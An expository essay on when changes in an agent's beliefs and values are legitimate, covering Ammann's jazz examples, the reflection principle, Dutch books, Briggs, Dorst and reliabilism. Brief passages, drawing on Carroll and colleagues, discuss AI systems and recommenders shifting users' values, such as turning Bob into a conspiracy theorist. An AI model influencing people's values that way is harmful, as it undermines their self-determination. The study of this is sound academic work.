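# Legitimate and illegitimate ways for an agent to change its own beliefs and values

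## What it means to call a change of belief or value legitimate

Philosophers, and more recently researchers in artificial intelligence, call a change in a person's beliefs or values legitimate when it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ends up believing or valuing. Such changes happen in very different ways. A juror may change her mind after hearing testimony, and a student may practise the violin until she loves it. A cult may wear down a recruit, and a drug may lift a person's depression and alter what seems worth doing. AI researchers took up the question of legitimacy partly because recommender systems and chatbots can shift what their users want.

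### Beliefs, values and changes in them

An agent is anything, whether a person or a machine, that holds beliefs and values and acts on them. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella thinks rain is possible but unlikely, her credence in rain might be 0.3. An update is any change in an agent's credences, whatever caused it. The commuter updates when a dark cloud raises her credence to 0.6, and she would also update if a gloomy mood raised it by the same amount.

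Values are what an agent cares about for its own sake, but many wants depend on other wants. In *Premise one*, the opening argument of a series on how values change, Nora Ammann (2023) gives the example of someone who likes chocolate and wants a yellow box within reach because he believes there is chocolate in it. When he finds the box empty, he loses interest in it. He still likes chocolate, and only his belief about what the box contains has changed. Ammann warns against taking this kind of explanation too far. One can always posit a deeper, fixed value, such as pleasure, and redescribe every apparent change in values as a discovery about how to get it, but an account that can fit any case explains very little.

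Formal work represents values by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by its credences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses the umbrella to show that a choice depends on both credences and utilities. To take some invented numbers, suppose the commuter values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. If her credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and carrying it has 8, so she carries it. If a forecast lowers her credence to 0.1, leaving it rises to 9 and she leaves it. But she would also leave it at a credence of 0.3 if she had come to dislike carrying things and valued the dry walk with an umbrella at only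 6. Someone who sees only that she left the umbrella cannot tell whether her credence or her values changed. A utility function is also a simplification, since people hold values they cannot always weigh on a single scale, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own beliefs, values or way of reasoning. It can be done without surgery or rewriting code. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Giang is confident that his tastes will become more like his friend Gail's if he spends more time with her. If he seeks out her company for that reason, he is modifying himself.

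### Daniel and Elsa

In the next part of her series, Ammann claims that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and she argues for this using the examples of two people who both come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring, and he slept through part of a concert he attended with a friend who adores it. Still, he has an inkling that there is something in the music he cannot yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it as his friend does. Elsa does not care for jazz either, but she comes to love it after joining a cult that venerates it and subjects its members to coercive persuasion, including psychoactive substances, until they love it too.

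Most people will find something wrong in Elsa's case and nothing much wrong in Daniel's. Both now love jazz, so the difference must lie in how each came to love it. This is what Ammann means by calling legitimacy a procedural notion. It is the process of change that is legitimate or illegitimate, and she proposes that this process should be self-determined. Her argument depends only on there being a difference between legitimate and illegitimate changes. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and she does not claim that every change falls on one side or the other.

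Other researchers have drawn a similar distinction, though they don't always specify where the line falls. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on moral judgements that shift over time, suggests that an AI system learning from those judgements should ideally follow the legitimate shifts and might ignore the illegitimate ones. It adds that nobody can tell the two apart without understanding the mechanism behind each shift, which is also a procedural requirement.

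Ammann took the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where, as she reads it, it refers to procedural properties of institutions. The closest match in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) is Philip Pettit's view. He holds that a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can therefore impose a perfectly just order illegitimately, or be legitimate and fail to impose a just one. Similarly, Elsa's love of jazz is unobjectionable in itself, but it came about in an inappropriate way.

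Not every political philosopher accepts such a clean split, though. John Rawls held that legitimate institutions may be unjust but that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. Jeremy Bentham judged a law's legitimacy by whether it contributes to the citizens' happiness, and so by its results. The political analogy therefore helps us understand the procedural usage but doesn't show that it is correct. Someone who took Bentham's view of changes in values would ask why we shouldn't just judge a change by how it turned out.

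### Why the result cannot be the test

A change of values is hard to judge by how it turned out, because it also changes the standard for judging the result. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh has had a novel in her head for five years. She knows that writing it would raise her literary standards, and that the book would meet her current standards but not her new ones. She will therefore regret writing it if she does, but if she doesn't, she will keep her current standards and wish she had. In another example, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. She would find police work frustrating with her current values, but she expects police training to make her value conformity more, after which the job would suit her well. In both cases, whether the choice turned out well depends on whether it is judged by the earlier self's standard or the later one's.

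Appealing to higher-order preferences, meaning what people want to want, may not help settle whether a change is legitimate. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that the selves before and after a major change can differ in these preferences too.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the difficulty into mathematics. They model a person who interacts with an AI system and whose cognitive state, written θ, covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things. Each state comes with its own reward function R_θ, which scores whatever happens at each step. Write V_θ(π) for the expected total score of a policy π (a rule for choosing the system's actions) when R_θ scores every step, whatever state the person has moved to by then. The policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy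 does better by that measure:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain material. Before seeing it, Bob wants the system never to show it to him, even if he were to become a believer. If he became a believer, he would want the system always to show it, even if he were to stop believing. The formalism provides no way to choose between these preferences.

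Most readers side with the first Bob. But Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence can look desirable if we keep the same mathematics and tell a different story about what the symbols represent. The scores before and after therefore do not determine which self to trust. This does not show that the process determines it, since a new story can change what Bob comes to value as well as how. Daniel and Elsa are better evidence on that point, because their stories end with the same value and differ only in how that value was reached.

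Even if values can be correct or mistaken in their own right, and so there is an outside standard for them, that standard would not explain the difference between Daniel and Elsa, because both have the same love of jazz.

Changes of belief are easier to judge than changes of value, because changing a belief does not change the standard of truth it is judged by. A change in the commuter's credence about rain does not affect what counts as rain. Ammann explains the contrast in terms of direction of fit, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe: an agent should change its beliefs to fit the world, but it tries to change the world to fit its values. She adds that once values can change too, it is no longer obvious when the agent should change the world to fit its values and when it should change its values to fit the world.

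Some apparent changes of value can also be judged by truth. The man with the yellow box learned something, and his new wants are better informed than his old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that this holds for what they call genuine value change. When someone's informed preferences shift through drift, an act of will or a transformation, they say, the later preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the earlier ones.

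### What people confuse with legitimacy

Beliefs have an outside standard, truth, but a change of belief can be legitimate without meeting it, and meeting it is not enough to make a change legitimate. A juror who weighs honest testimony with care changes their belief legitimately even if they end up convinced of something false. If a hypnotist plants a belief in someone, the change is illegitimate even if the belief is true. The same goes for whether a new value is good and whether the change to it was legitimate, as Elsa's case shows if loving jazz is a good thing.

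Rationality depends on whether beliefs fit the evidence and choices fit beliefs and values. Elsa may be perfectly rational after the cult has changed her, since she loves jazz and therefore buys the records. Daniel's rationality is harder to judge, because his original tastes made several weeks of jazz mostly boring. Ammann borrows a term from the philosopher Agnes Callard and says that Daniel acted on proleptic reasons, which rest on a value that the person can so far grasp only in part. Callard thinks that guiding oneself towards a value in this way is rational. Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, writes about transformative experiences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines as experiences that both teach a person what something is like and change features such as core preferences and life goals. Ammann reads Paul as treating the decision to undergo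 one as irrational or outside rationality altogether. We can judge that Daniel did nothing illegitimate without settling that dispute. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) likewise separates the questions that changing values raise about rational choice from those they raise about autonomy, and thinks that philosophers have hardly considered the latter.

Endorsement is an agent's own approval of a belief, a value or a change, such as Elsa's approval of her love of jazz. It is probably the notion that people most often mistake for legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" descriptively, for a regime whose subjects believe in it, whereas the normative sense concerns whether the regime's power is justified. Endorsement corresponds to Weber's sense. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on when to trust an AI system's reasoning, gives the example of a drunk man who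 approves of the contract he is signing, though a court may still refuse to enforce it. The essay reserves "legitimacy" for the ideal that endorsement aims at and can miss.

Approval after the event is especially weak evidence of legitimacy when the change itself produced the approval. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a government that nudges a contentedly child-free man into adopting. He bonds with the child, his values reverse, and he is glad of the nudge, but his gladness seems a poor defence of what the government did. The same confusion can arise in practical work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, does not count a change as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. The first two conditions concern the process, but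 the third is endorsement, a feeling Elsa could sincerely report.

The last distinction is between a legitimate change and one that is acceptable all things considered. A legitimate change comes about in an acceptable way, but its result can still be terrible. For example, a man might freely and knowingly reason himself into cruelty. A reader of Ammann's series raised the opposite case, a change that a person would endorse both now and with far more knowledge and better judgement, but whose course cannot be altered once it has begun. The reader compared it to a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway risks injury. Such a change looks illegitimate by Ammann's standard, which gives weight to being able to slow, halt or redirect the process, but it may still be acceptable. The reader concluded that acceptability depends on the person's own opinion as well as on the nature of the change.

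Ammann granted that the example has some force, since people can be better off for having bound themselves to go through with something. She doubted the appeal to a better-informed self's approval, because there may be several such selves with different opinions, and in practice nobody knows what any of them would accept. She also conceded that legitimacy is a limited criterion, since anyone who permits only legitimate changes will miss some good ones. For example, they could not press a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless some sophisticated process behind the button made the change legitimate for everyone involved. She accepts this because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse. Her points are a reason for caution, but they do not refute the reader's distinction. Whether crossing the bridge is illegitimate is less clear, because a walker who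 knew beforehand that they could not stop has arguably determined the whole crossing, and an account that puts less weight on being able to stop midway would count it as legitimate.

Proposals about what makes a way of changing acceptable fall into five groups. The first requires an agent's present credences to match the credences it expects to hold later. On reliability accounts, a change of belief is legitimate if the method that produced it tends to produce accurate beliefs. For values, a common proposal is that the change should be acceptable by the standards of the agent's current values. On endorsement tests, legitimacy depends on the agent's own verdict before the change, after it, or both. On historical accounts, it depends on how the change came about, including who or what steered it.

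## Trusting the beliefs one expects to hold later

The commuter whose credence in rain is 0.3 will hear a forecast tomorrow morning. She cannot tell tonight which forecast it will be, but she has some idea of how each one would change her credence. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued, in a paper called "Belief and the Will", that her credence tonight should already fit the credences she may have tomorrow. His reflection principle requires an agent to treat her future self as an expert. Write P_0 for her credences now, P_1 for her credences at some later time, A for any proposition, and r for a number between 0 and 1. The principle is then

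$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". On the supposition that she will later have credence r in A, her present credence in A should be r. If she is certain that she will be 0.9 confident of rain tomorrow morning, she should be 0.9 confident of it now.

### Present credence as an average of later ones

Usually the commuter does not know what her later credence will be. The rules of probability let her split her present credence in A according to the values it might take later, and the reflection principle then lets her replace each conditional credence with r:

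$$P_0(A) = \sum_r P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r)\,P_0(P_1(A)=r) = \sum_r r\,P_0(P_1(A)=r)$$

The sum on the right is her expected future credence, the average of the credences she might come to have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the forecast will raise her credence in rain to 0.9 and a 0.75 chance that it will lower it to 0.1. Her expected future credence is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which matches the credence she has tonight. If she thought the two forecasts equally likely, her expected future credence would be 0.5, which would not match. Either she should already be more confident of rain, or she is wrong about how likely each forecast is.

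This equality is weaker than the principle it follows from. Suppose the commuter's mood tomorrow is equally likely to raise her credence to 0.4 or lower it to 0.2, and has nothing to do with the weather. Her expected future credence is still 0.3. But if she learned tonight that her mood would raise her credence to 0.4, she would have no reason to think rain was more likely, so the reflection principle fails even though the equality holds.

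The principle is most attractive for someone whose job is to have opinions. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) describes a weather forecaster called Piero who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight by a written set of rules. Suppose the rules will put the morning figure below 20 per cent whatever data come in. Piero's procedure is then clearly flawed, because his audience uses the evening figure as the best available estimate of the morning one, and his rules guarantee that this estimate is too high.

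### A series of bets that loses for certain

Van Fraassen's original argument for the reflection principle was about bets. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.6 should consider $60 a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a general recipe for building one against anyone who violates the reflection principle.

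Suppose the commuter knows that she overreacts to gloomy forecasts. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence in rain will rise to 0.9 tomorrow, but that if it does, rain will really be only 0.6 likely. Tonight she sells a bookmaker a rain ticket for $60, and they agree to cancel the sale unless her credence rises to 0.9. She also bets the bookmaker $15 at even odds that it will rise. If it does, the bookmaker offers tomorrow to sell the ticket back to her for $90, which by then she considers fair.

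| Trade | If her credence rises to 0.9 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket tonight | gains $60 | sale cancelled |
| Even bet on her own credence | gains $15 | loses $15 |
| Buys the ticket back tomorrow | loses $90 | no trade |
| Total | loses $15 | loses $15 |

Once she has bought the ticket back, the weather no longer affects her loss, and the bookmaker has made $15 without knowing anything she did not know. In general, the loss is the size of the ticket, times the probability she assigns to having the later credence, times the difference between that credence and her present conditional credence. Here that is $100 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = $15.

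Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent who sees the loss coming will refuse the first bets. That would save her money, but she would still consider each trade fair, which is the mismatch the argument is supposed to expose. David Christensen raises the more fundamental objection that beliefs have to be consistent at any one time but not across time, just as one person's beliefs don't have to be consistent with another's. Briggs replies that planning would be impossible if a person's earlier and later beliefs were no more connected than those of two strangers. That seems right, but it only shows that some coherence over time is necessary, and the reflection principle might demand too much.

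A sure loss over time may not be evidence of irrationality, because a change in values can also lead to one. Van Fraassen imagines a boy called Pierino who now thinks one toy block is worth three marbles, and who knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Today he can sell three marbles for one block, and next year he can buy them back for nine blocks, at prices he considers fair each time. He ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen finds Pierino's attitude puzzling, but a child who expects to lose interest in blocks isn't obviously making a mistake, and his loss may show only that his standards will change.

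### The flying drug and the forgotten dinner

In "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that gives anyone who takes it a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.001 that she can fly and becomes certain that somebody will give her the drug tonight. The reflection principle implies that she should raise her credence to 0.99 immediately. If she thinks there is only a 0.5 chance of getting the drug, she should raise it to her expected future credence, which is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.5. Both conclusions are absurd, because being about to take LSQ is no evidence that anyone can fly. She should stay at 0.001, even though a bookmaker with $100 tickets could then use the method above to take about $49 from her in the second case.

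William Talbott's example, also from 1991, raises the same problem with ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. In Briggs's version, someone knows they are eating spaghetti for dinner. Later they will have forgotten this particular dinner but will remember that they have spaghetti about one evening in ten, so their credence that they had it tonight will be 0.1. The reflection principle implies that their credence should be 0.1 now, while they are eating it. The later self reasons sensibly from what they still know, but they know less than the earlier self does.

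Frank Arntzenius describes a case in which a person should not adopt the belief he expects to hold later, even though he will forget nothing. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to the city of Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the journey with false ones of the mountains. The coin sends him by the mountains, and he can see them around him. But he knows that when he arrives, his credence that he came this way will fall to 0.5, because he would remember the mountains whichever way he had come. He will be right to doubt his memory then, even though nobody will have tampered with it. While he can still see the mountains, he should remain certain that he is travelling through them.

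Most philosophers find the principle implausible because of cases like these, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, a paper on the betting arguments.

### Van Fraassen's replies

In 1984 van Fraassen relied on the betting argument and on the idea that stating a credence commits a person to something, much as a promise does. By 1995 he had dropped the betting argument, which he thought made the question depend on an oversimplified theory of decisions, and had developed the idea of commitment. The later paper takes its title from Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will make him think he should steer for the rocks.

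Van Fraassen first replies that the principle concerns only opinions that are the agent's own. If she will be dead or in a coma, she will have no opinions for her current ones to match. He says much the same of someone who talks in her sleep or repeats what a hypnotist has planted in her. He puts Christensen's drugs in this category too, so the woman does not need to defer in advance to a credence that comes from LSQ.

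This works for the coma but is much less convincing for the drug. A woman on LSQ can still talk, draw conclusions and make bets, and if she steps off a wall because she thinks she will fly, the natural explanation is that she believes it. Van Fraassen admits that these cases lie on a continuum, which includes a dinner guest who feels confident of driving home after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed restricting the principle to changes that the agent classifies as reasonable. Van Fraassen considered this a revision of the principle and wanted to defend the original. But to decide whose opinion the drugged belief is, we need to judge how the drug produced it, which is close to the judgement that Jeffrey asked for.

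Van Fraassen's other reply is about integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical. She is not a materialist, but she knows that her diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict that she will become a materialist. Since she has been warned, she can correct for the deficiency's influence. If that influence is too strong to correct for, her later beliefs won't be genuine opinions, and his first reply applies.

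Van Fraassen treats such a resolution as a commitment rather than a prediction based on evidence. He compares it to a proposal of marriage. If a woman tells her suitor that she fully intends to marry him, and that 78 per cent of such intentions lead to marriage, he has a problem even if both statements are true. This is a good point about commitment, but someone deciding whether to book a wedding hall would still want to know the 78 per cent figure. Similarly, if a scientist learned that most of her forewarned colleagues had given in while still reasoning well about everything else, she would need to take that into account, however sincere her own resolution was.

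To reconcile the principle with forgetting, van Fraassen proposes that the later self should have an opinion about how often they ate a food, but no definite opinion about whether they ate it on a particular day. A completely vague opinion covers every value from 0 to 1, including the earlier self's credence, so the two don't conflict. But this requires the later self to ignore what they know. Someone who remembers having spaghetti one evening in ten would be foolish to bet at even odds that they had it on an arbitrary evening, and a credence of 0.1 seems exactly right.

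### When the principle does follow

Briggs keeps the principle but adds conditions, which are based on a standard updating rule called conditionalization. Under this rule, an agent who learns E and nothing more should set her new credence in A to her previous credence in A given E.

$$P_1(A) = P_0(A \mid E) = \frac{P_0(A \text{ and } E)}{P_0(E)}$$

The agent must be certain that she will update by conditionalization and that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true. Briggs also makes the idealising assumptions that the agent knows her present credences, that exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will turn up, and that she is certain conditionalization is the right way to update. Under these conditions, the reflection principle follows from the rules of probability, with no appeal to betting.

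Suppose that two different forecasts, heavy cloud and a storm warning, would each bring the commuter's credence in rain to 0.9. Since she will conditionalize, her present credence in rain given each forecast must already be 0.9. If she supposes only that she will end up at 0.9, she doesn't know which of the two forecasts she will have heard, but her credence in rain on that supposition is an average of 0.9 and 0.9, which is 0.9.

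Each counterexample breaks one of the conditions. The drug LSQ either makes people believe more than their evidence supports or gives them false evidence. A drug that impaired reasoning without planting any particular belief would also leave the agent unsure that she would conditionalize. Forgetting breaks the same condition, because an agent who only conditionalizes stays certain of anything she was already certain of. Conditionalization therefore cannot explain why the Shangri-la traveller's credence falls from 1 to 0.5.

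The qualified principle can still require an agent to change her beliefs now. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months and are justified in doing so. According to Briggs, the scientist should lower her credence before the contrary evidence arrives if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly.

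Few people can be certain that they will always update properly, so Briggs also gives a version for people who only come close:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

Here D_r is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. In one example, which Briggs adapts from Maher, a magician called Persi tells a friend how a fair coin has landed. The friend is 0.9 confident that Persi knows, but she also knows he is so persuasive that she will become certain of whatever he tells her. If he reports heads, there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he has guessed correctly, so her evidence will support a credence of 0.95. Her later credence will be 1, so D_r is 0.05. In the LSQ case D_r is 0.99 − 0.001, and subtracting it from 0.99 gives 0.001, the credence the woman should have.

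The formula holds for any agent whose credences obey the rules of probability. It shows how far to discount a later credence, but the agent must first use her current credences to decide what the evidence would support.

### What the sure loss reveals

If the woman who expects LSQ is right to keep her credence at 0.001, the Dutch book against her needs another explanation. Briggs argues that the bets reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. Believing both a claim and its negation is incoherent because the two beliefs cannot both be true, but someone who suspects that some of their beliefs contradict each other is doubting themselves, and the suspicion may well be correct.

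Briggs tells the two apart by asking how the bets the agent actually makes would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which her credences would have led her to bet differently. If the commuter's credence does not rise to 0.9, she makes only the two bets of the night before and loses $15. But if her credence had risen and the day had stayed dry, those same two bets would have earned her $60 for the ticket and $15 from the even bet, a total of $75. Since the two bets do not lose in every possible situation, they show only that she suspected she might overreact, not that she is incoherent. If she does overreact and buys the ticket back, the three bets together lose in every situation, and by Briggs's test she has become incoherent over time.

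The paper *Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that the test sets an unreasonably high standard for coherence and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. If so, it is less clear what a sure loss over time shows. The qualified principle doesn't depend on the test, because Briggs derives it without any bets.

### Updates in which nothing is learned for certain

Conditionalization requires the agent to become certain of something, and experience often isn't like that. Suppose the commuter glances out of the window at dusk and thinks she sees a rain cloud. Her credence that there is one rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but there is no proposition about the glimpse that she could state and be certain of. Jeffrey gave a rule for such cases. If the glimpse directly changes only her credence in E, and leaves her credences given E and given not-E as they were, then

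$$P_1(A) = P_0(A \mid E)\,P_1(E) + P_0(A \mid \text{not } E)\,P_1(\text{not } E)$$

If her credence in rain is 0.7 given a rain cloud and 0.2 given none, then her credence in rain before the glimpse is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.3. The glimpse raises her credence in a rain cloud from 0.2 to 0.6, which raises her credence in rain to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Jeffrey's rule determines how a change in one credence should affect the others, but not what the first change should be. It would allow the commuter to move to 0.95 after the same glimpse, or to change her credence because of a gloomy mood. The philosopher Brian Skyrms also considered agents whose credences change after an experience, but who cannot name any proposition that the experience bore on directly. Even Jeffrey's rule cannot be applied to these agents, because it needs a change in the credence of such a proposition as its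 input.

Reflection also requires the commuter's present credence to equal the credence she expects to have later, on average. Before she looks out of the window, she might think there is a 0.2 chance that the glimpse will raise her credence in a rain cloud to 0.6 and a 0.8 chance that it will lower it to 0.1. The weighted average is 0.2, which is her present credence. If she expected looking to make her more confident on average, she would have to raise her credence beforehand or else distrust the glimpse. This constraint is largely why van Fraassen valued reflection. He denied that rational people must always conditionalize, and he offered reflection as a partial answer to the question "if not Conditionalization, then what?"

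The answer is only partial because the averages can be equal even when credences change for reasons unrelated to evidence, as the commuter's did with her moods. The full reflection principle rules out those changes, but only because she already thinks her moods are irrelevant to the weather. If she thought they were sensitive to air pressure, she might be right to follow them, and her credences before and after would not settle which view of her moods is correct.

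### Why free evidence is worth having

An agent also has a practical reason to want her beliefs to satisfy the principle as they change. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she decides. Without a forecast, the commuter in the umbrella example does best to carry the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 8. If she hears the forecast first, there is a 0.25 chance that her credence in rain will rise to 0.9 and she will carry the umbrella (expected utility 8), and a 0.75 chance that it will fall to 0.1 and she will leave the umbrella at home (expected utility 9). Her expected utility with the forecast is therefore 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 9 = 8.75.

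The general proof compares two ways of choosing. Write U_e(a) for the expected utility of an act a after evidence e, and U_0(a) for its expected utility now. Then

$$\sum_e P_0(e)\,\max_a U_e(a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P_0(e)\,U_e(a) \;=\; \max_a U_0(a)$$

On the left, the agent waits for the evidence and then picks the best act given what she learns. In the middle, she must choose one act for every possible piece of evidence, which cannot be better than choosing after she learns. The final step is an equality because an agent who conditionalizes on true evidence expects, on average, to value each act later as she does now.

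That last step fails for the drug. Suppose the woman is standing on a high wall and values staying put at 0, flying at 10 and falling at −100. On LSQ she would give jumping an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and she would jump. But jumping is worth about −99.9 by her present credences. She should refuse the drug even if it is free, although she knows she would be delighted to have taken it.

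Dorst's *Evidence* describes other limits of Good's result. The result doesn't account for the resources needed to get and use the evidence, the risk of misusing it, or its other effects on the agent, such as a change in her values. Police training would teach Aneri something, but it would also make her value conformity more, so Good's result doesn't show that she should accept it.

### A weaker principle for people who doubt themselves

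Good also assumed that agents are certain of what their evidence supports. Dorst thinks people often should not be certain of this, for instance when someone equally competent has looked at the same evidence and disagrees. He therefore asks how far an agent should defer to the credences her evidence supports when she isn't sure what those are.

An agent cannot always adopt a credence just because she learns it is the correct response to her evidence. Suppose a woman and her colleague Imani have the same evidence, and exactly one of them has responded to it correctly. Imani is certain that she herself did, while the woman thinks it equally likely to be either of them. The woman now learns that the correct credence in "Imani responded correctly" is 0.5. If she followed the reflection principle, she would adopt 0.5. But only she has that credence, so she must be the one who responded correctly,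 and her credence in Imani should fall to 0. Dorst shows that any agent who defers in this way must be certain that her evidence leaves no doubt about what it supports.

His replacement is a principle called Trust. Write P(p) for the credence in a proposition p that the evidence supports, whatever it is. In its simplest form Trust is

$$P(p \mid P(p) \ge t) \ge t$$

Trust requires that if the agent learns that her evidence supports being at least 0.7 confident of something, she should be at least 0.7 confident of it. It also requires this on the supposition of any further information. Unlike reflection, Trust concerns only thresholds. When the woman learned that the correct credence in Imani was exactly 0.5, she learned that it was not 1, which counted against Imani. Learning that it is at least 0.5 would rule nothing out, so she would stay at 0.5. If she learned that it was at least 0.7,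 the correct credence could only be Imani's, and she should become certain that Imani was right.

Trust allows self-doubt but limits it. For example, if an agent should be at least 0.9 confident that she should be at least 0.9 confident of something, she should be at least 0.81 confident of it. Trust also rules out a case Dorst describes, in which Sybil and Phan each have a credence of 0.9 that the other has responded correctly to their shared evidence, and both are sure that one of them has. Whichever of them it is, the correct credence favours the other. They could therefore know in advance that anyone who bet at even odds as the evidence recommended would lose, so they would do better not to bet.

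Dorst argues that Trust is necessary and sufficient for Good's result once agents can doubt what their evidence supports. He proves for all the models he considers that if free evidence is always worth using, Trust must hold. He proves that Trust is enough to make free evidence worth using only for models in which all the uncertainty about what to think comes from uncertainty about what to be sure of, and he conjectures that this holds more generally. Trust also implies that anyone who should be sure of something should also be sure that they should be, which he admits is controversial.

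Trust applies to the beliefs an agent expects to hold later only if they are the ones her evidence will then support and she will have at least as much evidence as she has now. The woman on LSQ fails the first condition, and the diner who forgets the spaghetti fails the second.

### Why the principle cannot define legitimacy

Every defensible version of the principle therefore assumes that the later belief will be formed in a good way. Jeffrey restricted the principle to reasonable changes, Briggs to conditionalizing on true evidence, and Dorst to what the evidence supports. Van Fraassen kept his wording but restricted what counts as an opinion. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general.

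In another of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where every professor believes that people may choose their beliefs, and she expects that studying there would make her 0.9 confident that God exists. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, this expectation gives her no reason to become more confident now. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, she should be 0.9 confident given that she will study there and reach that confidence. If she thinks it would do some of both, the answer is somewhere in between. She cannot use the principle to find out which kind of university it is, because she has to judge that before applying it.

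She can still use it to catch herself in an inconsistency. If she calls the doctorate an education, expects it to convert her, and doesn't move at all towards belief, then she either doesn't really consider it an education or hasn't thought through what she expects to learn. But satisfying the principle proves little. A recruit who is convinced that his cult reveals the truth will expect to believe its doctrines next year and take that as a reason to believe them now, so his present and expected credences agree. An AI system that trusted all its future beliefs would also satisfy the principle. The recruit's trust is misplaced because the cult would have convinced him whether or not its doctrines were true, and he can't detect that by comparing his present credences with next year's.

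## Reliability as the test of a change in belief

The problem with the recruit's trust in his cult lies in how he came to believe its doctrines, so we can ask how often people who form beliefs that way turn out to be right. On this view, an update is legitimate when the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs or accurate credences. The process might be eyesight, mental arithmetic or a habit of trusting newspapers, and the agent doesn't need to know how reliable the process is.

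Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the idea its best-known form. Goldman observed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, all lead to error much of the time, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly lead to truth. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. He set no exact threshold for reliability, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification is vague, but he did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false.

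Goldman was asking what makes a belief justified, which is not quite the same as what makes a change of belief legitimate. Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, so he requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths when its premises are true. But for a conclusion to be justified, he requires every earlier step to have been sound as well. If the recruit reasons flawlessly from the cult's doctrines to a new conclusion, that conclusion is still unjustified, because his earlier steps were not sound. Goldman also describes a variant, terminal-phase reliabilism, that considers only the last step. This is the better test for a single change, because the recruit's latest inference was fine and the illegitimate change was his earlier acceptance of the doctrines.

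### Calibration and accuracy

Counting true and false beliefs works badly for an agent who holds most of them with a credence between 0 and 1. A method for setting credences is calibrated if its credences match how often the propositions are true, so that nine in ten of the propositions to which it assigns 0.9 are true. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the commuter compares three ways of setting her credence in rain over 200 days, 60 of them wet. She scores each day by the squared difference between her credence and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better.

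| Method | Credences | Wet days | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 0.9 on 50 days, 0.1 on 150 | 45 of the 50, 15 of the 150 | 0.09 |
| Always use the yearly average | 0.3 on 200 days | 60 of the 200 | 0.21 |
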